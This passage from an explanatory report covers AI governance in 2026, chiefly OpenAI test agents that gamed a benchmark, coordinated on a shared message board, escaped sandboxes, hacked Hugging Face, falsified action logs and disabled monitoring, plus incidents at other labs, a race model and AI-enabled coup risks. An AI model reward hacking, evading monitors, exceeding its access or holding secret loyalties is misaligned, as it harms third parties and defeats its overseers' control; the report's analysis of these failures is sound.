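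The government was also divided. Agencies outside the Pentagon kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that is especially good at finding security flaws in software. In September the Pentagon had to reaffirm its blacklist after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Even so, it raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares in November, the largest such sale on record. It could refuse the Pentagon because it had many other customers. A company that depended on military contracts would probably have had to give in.

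Who prevailed depends on the goal. Hegseth did not get the unrestricted Claude he wanted, but he did get other suppliers who accepted his terms. Anthropic kept its own model from being used in two ways it opposed, at least under its contracts. If it also hoped to keep the American military from using any AI in those ways, it has less influence now than when it was a supplier.

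## AI agents that acted outside their instructions in 2026

The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would make it possible. That July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI found out a week after the attack ended.

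### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had turned off some of the safeguards it puts on its products to see what the models could do without them. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from the other agents. The agents could still fetch software packages from an internal store they all shared.

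According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in a shared store asking other agents for a missing file it needed. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store. In late June they gained administrator rights over it, and on 4 July they used it so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI cut off their access and later rebuilt the store, which wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board and regained access to the internet.

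METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, used the new board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. On 10 July an agent posted login details for Hugging Face accounts that it had found exposed online. From 11 July about 700 agents took part in an attack that used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's production systems. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack.

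The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face said the agents had also opened five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. In a reconstruction quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over a longer period, from 9 to 13 July.

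Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the attackers without knowing whose agents they were. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked any request containing real attack commands. The staff instead used a Chinese open-weights model on their own computers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. In this case, the AI companies' control of access hindered the victim, while the attacking agents ran without the usual restrictions.

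The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile OpenAI's agents had turned back to its network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster there. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably looking into the same incident. It made the incident public on 21 July.

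### Why the agents went so far

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. The test's designers had not realised that some of these had no solution. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked on a task.

Earlier training had also rewarded cheating. In one case OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. Like the coin-collecting agent, these agents had learned behaviour their developers did not intend, but they were far more capable of acting on it.

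The agents on the message board soon worked out how to produce the answers ExploitGym required. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although OpenAI gives more weight to a search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents obtained their answers, so they could have submitted them days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

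Working together made the agents more capable and, in some cases, less cautious. One agent organised much of the work and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Another wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, but carried on after a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents read the board and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

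Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some false entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors use. It also says that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and that there was little sign of them trying to fool human reviewers.

METR's account is the best independent evidence, but it has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. It also restricted them mainly to the events of 7 to 13 July, so they did not check the company's account of the earlier warnings or of its response.

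### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to sense the problem, decide what to do and intervene before the attack.

| Date | What staff noticed | Who responded, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | An internal team saw this, but its significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
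| 5 July | The crash of the shared store, and signs that agents had taken it over | Security staff closed the routes they knew about, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials in OpenAI's own network | Security staff began stopping the tests that day, and the response soon involved the whole company |

The main failure in May and June was that staff saw the behaviour but did not treat it as an emergency. In July, OpenAI did not detect the attack. It already had software that monitored its models' chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI has since admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

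OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so detecting the breach was easier than it would have been in July. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around the commercial version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the same test. If so, the company had effective safeguards but left them out of the tests where its models were most dangerous.

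Within about a day of understanding what was happening, OpenAI had begun disabling the test, cut many of the agents' connections and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. Finding everything took longer, and OpenAI did not shut down one overlooked version of the experimental model until 29 July.

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face, however. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face closed the flaws and removed the attackers. The incident also resembles the accidents Perrow studied, because the shared store connected parts of the system that OpenAI believed were separate.

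OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This is far faster than the eight days between the breach and the alert of 19 July, but agents could still do a lot before anyone stepped in. On the July board, they sent an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour. In the long term, OpenAI wants software to shut down the most serious cases automatically. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use.

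### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all in cybersecurity tests during which somebody had mistakenly left its models connected to the internet. Hindustan Times describes them:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
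- An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems then installed.

An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, reported the closest case involving Google's models. In October it gave Gemini 4 Argon agents an impossible task, partly to see whether they would behave like OpenAI's. Agents tried to break into Epoch AI's website and used false identities to ask its staff for test answers, but obtained no private data. Unlike OpenAI, Trajectory Labs had left the model's ordinary safeguards on, so those safeguards were not enough by themselves to prevent this behavior. But the firm had also told the agents to "NEVER stop, NEVER give up", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*.

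Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR. Its assistant, Muse, also reached ordinary users' data. One Meta employee found that Muse had read a private message in the encrypted app Signal, without permission as far as the employee could recall. Meta called such cases isolated. NewCore, a firm that sells security for AI agents, found that two of xAI's agents had tried 31 times in five days to open staff accounts, even after one owner had repeatedly told an agent not to act on its own. xAI then added a switch to turn the behaviour off. These cases partly reflect product design, since xAI had set its agents to act unprompted by default.

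It is hard to tell how common such behaviour is. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Its count depends on what people report, and the news from OpenAI probably prompted more reports.

### OpenAI's later disclosures and California's complaint

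In September OpenAI set up a framework for publishing cases in which its models had misbehaved, and released six that varied greatly in seriousness. One agent found and used somebody's exposed access key without permission, then invented financial figures when it still could not get the real ones. Another uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it in an answer, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

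Early in October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. This failure is more worrying because the company relies on monitoring to notice other failures. Later that month it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), the company rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. On 18 November it described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI suspects that training meant to protect its models from malicious instructions may have caused this.

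Two days earlier, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges in the complaint that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. According to Xinhua, he also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up, NPR reported. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

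If the figures are right, outsiders have seen only about a third of the incidents OpenAI knows of. That would weaken any claim based on the published cases, whether optimistic or pessimistic. But the company reported these incidents itself, and International Business Times UK's *California sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may be as minor as the uploaded file.

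In its complaint, the state seeks $2,500 from each of two named defendants for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a single violation by both, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI, although courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and seeks binding orders on how it develops and tests its models, which would take some decisions about safety away from the company.

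### The pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI could still stop its own work. In August it began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The same month it said that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, but it began releasing the model on 3 September.

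On 20 September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a finished product costs money, so the decision is stronger evidence of control than a promise to be careful.

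OpenAI ended that second pause on 1 October, resuming training 11 days after it stopped, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test systems. They escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with more effort.

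The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood, in a review earlier that year, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

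The pauses show that OpenAI's managers could still decide whether the company trained or released a model, but not that the company could reliably keep a running agent inside its limits. The September escape happened after OpenAI had strengthened its systems during the August pause to prevent such escapes.

### Who or what was to blame

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He pointed out that the agents had come back from Hugging Face and taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. In September, a United Nations scientific panel on AI had described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that standard, OpenAI lost control for more than a week in July, because although it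 could have shut the agents down at any time, it did not know what they were doing.

Bengio and colleagues' narrower definition of loss of control requires recovery to be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI did not lose control by that definition, because it recovered within days and at a cost it could bear. The attack fits better at the lower end of the scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, as a deviation that people could contain.

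Russell's view explains well why the agents, without direction, organised themselves, got past new barriers and attacked their own developer, but it is less helpful on why they had so much time to do it.

Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The warning in May, the decision to continue in June and the missing monitors all support his explanation. By 27 June OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using the store to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, so further misuse of it was foreseeable. It is less clear that anyone could have predicted 700 agents jointly attacking another company, which OpenAI calls the first known case of its kind.

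Bruce Schneier also holds the operators responsible. He compares an AI company to a dog owner who cannot excuse a bite by saying that the dog went rogue. The comparison is compatible with Russell's view. Owners are responsible for their dogs because dogs can act without orders, and a company can be responsible for failing to control an agent even if it really did lose control of it.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The incidents with models trained by Anthropic and Google support this. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent had already reported that it tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. OpenAI's argument explains why agents at many companies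 exceed their limits, but not why OpenAI resumed its tests three days after the agents had crashed its software store. As a defendant, OpenAI also has an interest in presenting the problem as industry-wide.

These explanations are more compatible than their proponents' disagreement suggests. Developers across the industry have trained agents that will break rules to complete a task, and in several cases a person's mistake gave those agents the opportunity to do so. This is close to what the fallibility argument predicts, except that the damage so far has been limited and companies have been able to repair most of it.

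### How strong the research evidence is

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious view than Russell. Their October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the whole of that property, and produced a result that would hold outside the experiment. If a study's evidence was insufficient on any of these, they classed it as speculative.

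| Property | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible, with the most evidence |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible |
| Agency, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible, from few or narrow studies |
| Situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its circumstances | Weakly implausible |
| Autonomous replication, meaning copying itself without help | Speculative, because the two studies disagree |

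Overall, Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. The main weakness was that most experiments took place in artificial settings, and no study scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. The reviewers still found the evidence weak even though they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

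The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of 2026. The attack would most strengthen the case for reward hacking and some kinds of deception, which now have evidence from outside an artificial experiment. Agents cheated on a test, tampered with records of their actions and broke into a real company's systems. Some also began gathering credentials and access that their own tasks didn't need but that might be useful to the group. This resembles the power-seeking that worries Uuk and colleagues most, though the agents were still working towards a better test score.

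Uuk and colleagues think that responsible researchers may never be able to test AI's most dangerous properties realistically, because a realistic test could itself cause the harm. OpenAI unintentionally ran a version of such a test when its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the attack provides little evidence about whether an agent could copy itself and survive a determined attempt to shut it down, because OpenAI stopped these agents soon after it noticed them.

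## Why no single developer or state sets the pace

OpenAI's managers could stop training their own models, and did so twice in 2026, but they had no way to stop other companies from training theirs. Every other leading developer is in the same position. In Chin and colleagues' terms, a company can be in control of the goal of releasing its own model only when the model is ready, but not of the goal that nobody should build models faster than people can check them. Sharma and Monalisa observe in the *Indian Express* that every company can think of itself as responsible even if the race is reckless.

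### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing the development of the most advanced AI.

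The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi points out that people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether the time to act had come. This helps explain why some signatories were so senior. They included Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So some of the people with the most say over their own companies' pace were telling the government that they could not set the pace of the whole industry.

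Signatories differed over who should act first. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

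Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that one leading AI developer has said it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. It adds that a court might treat an agreement to develop AI more slowly as a cartel, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. This legal uncertainty discourages companies from cooperating on safety even where cooperation might be legal.

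Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the employees on 12 September and argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models now. Two things had convinced him: AI's growing part in building its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If slowing down bought researchers an extra year or two, he thought, they could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

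1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

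Anthropic committed itself to the first, which needs no rival's consent.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would adopt the first step too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also endorsed the essay, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back what they had developed. Holding back a model protects the public from a dangerous product, but not from agents that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in July. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety concerns.

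The first American and Chinese reactions to the proposal were hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

### What the calls produced

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

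On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company can abandon it as soon as a rival pulls ahead. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, objected that the administration was leaving AI safety to "billionaire tech bros", according to The Contrarian's *What Do Dictators and Rogue AI Have in Common?*.

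Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic by November. He saw the accord as support for similar steps at other companies and welcomed the hotline. He now proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Four months after the employees' statement, Anthropic had started on the part it could do alone, but limits on speed, which need rivals to act together, were still a proposal.

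### A race between two developers

Axios compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A small game with invented payoffs shows how this outcome differs from one caused by a mistake.

Two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 for taking the lead and the other gets 1. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 2. Racing also makes a disaster more likely, so each developer that races lowers both payoffs by *c*, the added probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do to each developer.

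| Choices | Payoffs | If *c* = 0.5 | If *c* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 − *c* for the racer, 1 − *c* for the other | 3.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and −0.5 |
| Both race | 2 − 2*c* each | 1 each | −1 each |

Racing gains a developer 1 point and loses it *c* points, whatever the other developer does, so a developer does better by racing whenever *c* is below 1. At *c* = 0.5 both developers race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each. Each has correctly worked out its own gains and losses but ignored the losses its racing causes the other.

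Now suppose that *c* is really 1.5 but both developers believe it is 0.5. They still race, and get −1 each. If they had known the true value of *c*, both would have slowed down out of self-interest, without any agreement. Better information would prevent this loss, which comes from error, but not the loss at *c* = 0.5, which comes from the structure of the game.

One mistaken developer can do a lot of harm. If the true cost is 1.5 and only one developer underestimates it, that developer races and gets 2.5, while the careful one gets −0.5. With more developers, at least one is more likely to be mistaken. If six developers each had an independent 20 per cent chance of badly underestimating the cost, the chance that at least one did would be about 74 per cent.

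An enforceable agreement would change these incentives. Suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a developer that races, and a developer they catch incurs a penalty *f*. Racing is no longer worthwhile once *q* × *f* is greater than 1 − *c*. At *c* = 0.5, a penalty just above 0.5 is enough if inspectors catch every racer, but it must exceed 1 if they catch only half. This is why Amodei considers embedded evaluators essential to any agreement on pace. The same penalty would restrain developers who believe that *c* is 0.5 when it is 1.5.

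### What the game leaves out

The game has only one round, but real developers release models every few months and can respond to one another. Suppose the two developers play repeatedly at *c* = 0.5, and each slows down for as long as the other does. A developer that speeds up gains half a point in that round and loses 2 points in every later one. It does at least as well by staying slow if it gives each round at least a fifth of the weight of the round before.

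A truce between AI developers depends on each of them caring about later rounds of competition. That condition is easy to meet unless winning one round could end the competition. A developer might expect the first AI that can improve itself to give its owner a lead nobody could close. It would then have little reason to care about later rounds, so the truce would be weakest at the most dangerous point.

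The payoffs also leave out reputation. Amodei argues for a "Race to the Top", in which a company with good safety practices attracts staff and customers, and its rivals copy it to compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in such practices. If careful companies gain enough from this, slowing down could benefit them even without an agreement. But the evidence is mostly his own account, and he concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and such a company also speeds up the whole field.

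Investors, however, push companies not to slow down. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic made agreements worth up to $517 billion for computing capacity in the eleven months to August 2026. A company that has promised to spend so much needs its revenue to grow fast, so slowing down may be worth much less to it than the game assumes.

In the game, *c* does not depend on which developer races. But real developers may each think that a disaster is less likely if they are in front, and conclude that they should race for everyone's sake. Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries when he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

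Finally, nobody can measure *c*, and the people involved disagree enormously about it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that Trump told a technology conference in September that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". At least one of them is badly wrong, and Trump has far more power than Hubinger over what other people do.

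### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people lose control because organisations delegate it step by step, not because AI takes it. Eventually, nobody is in a position to say no. Society relies on governments, governments on AI companies, boards on executives, and users on developers. In each case, those making a decision may know more about it than the people who depend on them and have more to gain from going ahead.

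They set a demanding standard for control. Someone must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, and must have something to lose by failing to act. They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Who in the organisation can say no, and who is answerable for a yes?
2. Who outside the organisation checks its decisions, and what can they do if they disagree?
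3. What happens once AI builds new AI faster than people can check it?

An adequate answer has to include a name, a date, a number, and either a power to stop the system, one that somebody has already used or tested, or an admission that nobody has used or tested such a power.

The first question applies well to the Hugging Face attack. A better-behaved model might have prevented the attack, but so might someone with the authority and duty to overrule the on-call staff who let the test continue in June. The attack also bears on the third question, because OpenAI took about two months to understand the first signs, and it may have less time with the next models.

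Rosenbacke and colleagues compare Anthropic's embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent. A bank does not pay its supervisor directly, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. They argue that Anthropic's plan has none of these features. Supervisors can still fail to use their powers. The Swiss regulator had been concerned about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

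Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to begin by publishing their answers, which any company can do alone. Contracts that let an outsider stop a company's work would come later, followed by laws. This order avoids asking one company to slow down while its rivals race, but it barely reduces the incentive to race. Publication would help mainly by making it easier to see what a rival is doing.

As evidence that small beginnings can work, the paper lists fifty older mechanisms, including the football referee, quarantine and the product recall. It finds that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But a list of well-known mechanisms leaves out the rules that one party tried and nobody copied, so it can't show how often such a rule spreads. Three of its authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

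### Is "no one is in control" an excuse?

Rhodes, a former adviser to President Obama, thinks powerful people find it convenient to say that no one is in control. AI companies say only the government can slow them down, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both blame the race with China. He calls their powerlessness an illusion and complains that Amodei issues warnings "without changing course". He argues that governments could require standard safety tests before release, mandate reports of worrying incidents and set clear prohibitions. If they won't, he wants the companies to agree on a pause or a significant slowdown.

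The business professor and podcaster Galloway had already made a harsher version of this charge in *Techno-Narcissism* (2023). He wrote that technology leaders who predict catastrophe make the harm look like "the inevitable cost of progress" instead of the result of their own actions. He imagined Dr Frankenstein warning that his monster was unstoppable so that he could later shrug and say "I told you so". Galloway also suspected a commercial motive, because the licences Altman suggested to Congress could keep out new competitors. Kinzinger, in *AI Could Be Dangerous*, was similarly suspicious in September 2026 when fierce rivals backed the same rules within a day.

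The suspicion is reasonable, but a rule can benefit the companies that ask for it and still be necessary. Asking who could change the outcome is more useful, and the game helps answer that. At *c* = 0.5, a developer that slows down alone gets 0.5 instead of 1 and does not end the race. A developer that races could not have stopped the others by slowing down, but it still chose to race, and so added to the danger for everyone.

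A government has a much weaker excuse for not slowing companies on its own territory, because it can impose the same penalty on all of them at once. The US government showed that it can act against technology companies when it forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business and shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts. It has a better excuse when the competitor is China, which it cannot regulate. Rhodes is therefore largely right about the American government and only partly right about any single company. A company that says only the government can slow the race should at least ask it to do so. Amodei did that in November, although a company gives up far less by proposing a law than by slowing down.

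### When rivals have held back

Rival states can agree to restrain themselves. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed nearly 2,700 by the middle of 1991. Each side let the other's inspectors visit its missile sites at short notice and keep a permanent watch at the gates of one factory, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

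Both countries had also joined a ban on biological weapons, which opened for signature in 1972 and had no inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. Two cases cannot prove a rule, but the Soviet government behaved much better under the agreement that the Americans could check.

Galloway offers other examples of restraint, including the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which he says cost half a billion dollars a year, and bans on blinding lasers and cluster bombs. The cluster bomb ban is a poor example, because the United States, Russia and China never joined it. States find it easier to give up weapons they do not expect to need.

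The missile agreement had advantages that an agreement on AI would lack. Two governments controlled almost all the missiles concerned, inspectors could count them, and each side kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. An agreement on the pace of AI would have to cover several companies in at least two countries, and each would have to slow its work on the technology it considers most important.

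Inspectors could probably find the largest data centres because they use enormous amounts of electricity. But they would struggle to tell from outside whether the computers were training a new model or answering customers' questions. They would need access to the company's records and systems to find out, as Anthropic's evaluators have. Evaluators chosen by an American company can't tell the US government what a laboratory in Beijing is doing, and the Chinese government has little reason to trust their reports on a laboratory in San Francisco.

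## Concentrated power, gradual disempowerment and handing decisions to AI

People who worry about the race to build AI fear different outcomes. A few people could use advanced AI to rule everyone else if companies and governments keep control of it. Companies and governments could also lose control, either suddenly, to AI systems that resist correction, or over many years, as people in general lose influence without anyone seizing it. Protecting against one of these dangers can make another worse.

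### How a few people could seize power

Rulers have always depended on other people, who can refuse to help. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag legislators out and that he had not done so. The legislators voted to end martial law within hours. The court that removed Yoon from office said they were able to do this partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

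*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. The paper considers future systems that surpass people at most of the work a coup requires, such as planning, fighting, persuading and hacking. A leader with enough of these systems would need very few human supporters.

A head of government could do this openly by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Many armies require soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders, but an AI system will refuse them only if someone has trained it to. The leader might not have to automate the whole army, because small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army stood aside.

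The head of an AI project could instead give its models a secret loyalty. An army might buy the models, test them and find nothing wrong, and the models could still turn on the government later. Betley and colleagues' experiment with a trigger phrase makes this more plausible. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, so the project's head would have to tamper with only one generation.

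A small group could also gain power if it alone had access to a model much better than anyone else's. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their models internally, describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. If nobody checks how they use it, they could gradually turn it to their own aims. Outsiders who stole the system could do the same.

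Employees would lose influence too. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, which worked because the company was worth little without them. If AI did most of the research, a company's board or chief executive would have less reason to fear a walkout.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and share the most powerful systems among several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. The proposal about refusals conflicts with what armies want. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the appeals court treated the possibility of a model refusing an order as a danger in itself. A model also has to recognise unlawful orders to refuse them, and the two sides in an attempted coup will disagree about which orders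 are lawful.

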